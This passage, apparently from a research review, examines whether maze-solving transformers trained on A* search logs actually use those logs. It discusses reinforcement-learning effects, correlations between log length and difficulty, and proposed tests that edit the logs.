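After reinforcement learning, the share of all mazes where the Searchformer-style model with correct logs wrote an invalid log but a correct path rose from about 11% to 50%. The share with a valid log and a correct path fell from 46% to 39%, so the overall increase in correct paths came entirely from mazes with invalid logs. Reinforcement learning doesn't always make logs worse, since log validity rose slightly on Wilson mazes.

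The most common new error in the Searchformer-style model was closing a cell that wasn't in the frontier. Across all five maze types, its share of outputs rose from 18% to 40%. The model may have abandoned the search, or it may have learned to skip some "create" entries, which would make the log invalid but not necessarily the route. Counting every error, instead of only the first, would help distinguish these explanations.

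Reinforcement learning also weakens the inference about swapped models. It rewards any change to the log that leads to more correct paths, so a log that was irrelevant at first could become useful. Results from before GRPO are cleaner evidence that these models take the walls from the prompt.

### Log length and difficulty

If a model used its log to search, harder mazes should lead to longer logs. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, compared the length of the logs written by the Wilson model with the length of the A* log for the same maze. The later study adds correlations. The Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, while the Spearman correlation compares only their rank order:

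| Test mazes | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Searchformer-style | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| All five types | 0.01 | 0.41 |

On Wilson mazes, ranking the mazes by the length of the model's log gives almost the same order as ranking them by the number of steps A* needs. The Pearson correlation is lower, probably because a few logs are far too long and outliers affect it much more than they affect a rank correlation. On Searchformer-style mazes, where the model solves none, log length is unrelated to difficulty. Palod and colleagues conclude that length reflects how close a maze is to the training data. The evidence supports this for unfamiliar mazes, but a model that reproduces A* well on familiar ones will also write longer logs when A* needs more steps.

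They then gave the model 100 grids without any walls. It solved only five, and some of its logs ran to the limit of 32,000 tokens. This is good evidence that the model hadn't learned a general search procedure, since a correct implementation of A* would solve every one.

It is weaker evidence about difficulty, because empty grids have the same two problems as the sparsely walled mazes that Dualformer failed to solve. Many cells tie for the lowest f, and the prompt is unusually short. A Wilson maze of this size always has 449 free cells and 451 walls, so every training prompt listed 451 walls.

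### Whether a faulty log can still guide the path

A log can contain an error and still help produce the path. If a model does not create the dead end (2,2) in the 3×3 example but records the correct branch, the rest of the log still leads to the target. In the word problems that Puduppully and colleagues studied, a model can also reach the correct answer despite a wrong step. On the hardest problems, 750 correct answers followed invalid traces. In 234 of these, the model used the wrong quantity in a step, but it had the same value as the right one or gave the same result.

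Whether a model relies on its written steps may also depend on the task. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* used interventions to find which internal vectors affected the final answer. On a task that required following two relations in order, it found a clear chain of dependence through the middle and upper layers. On comparison and sorting, it found no clear correspondence between particular tokens and the answer in models trained with written reasoning.

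The most direct test is to change the written search while keeping the maze and the model the same. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) does this with a model that makes navigation decisions from images. When the researchers changed only the direction words in the model's reasoning, such as replacing "left" with "right", its performance collapsed. They take this as evidence that the model follows the conclusion of its reasoning, but a model that only copied the direction words would fail in the same way.

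A maze log allows a cleaner version of the test because it contains no instructions to copy. In the example maze, with origin (0,0) and target (1,0), researchers could insert entries in which A* creates and closes (1,0) right after (0,0), as if no wall separated them. A model that relies on its log should step through the wall, while one that relies on the prompt should still take the five-step detour. Comparing models trained on correct logs with models trained on swapped logs would show whether training on correct logs makes a model depend on them.
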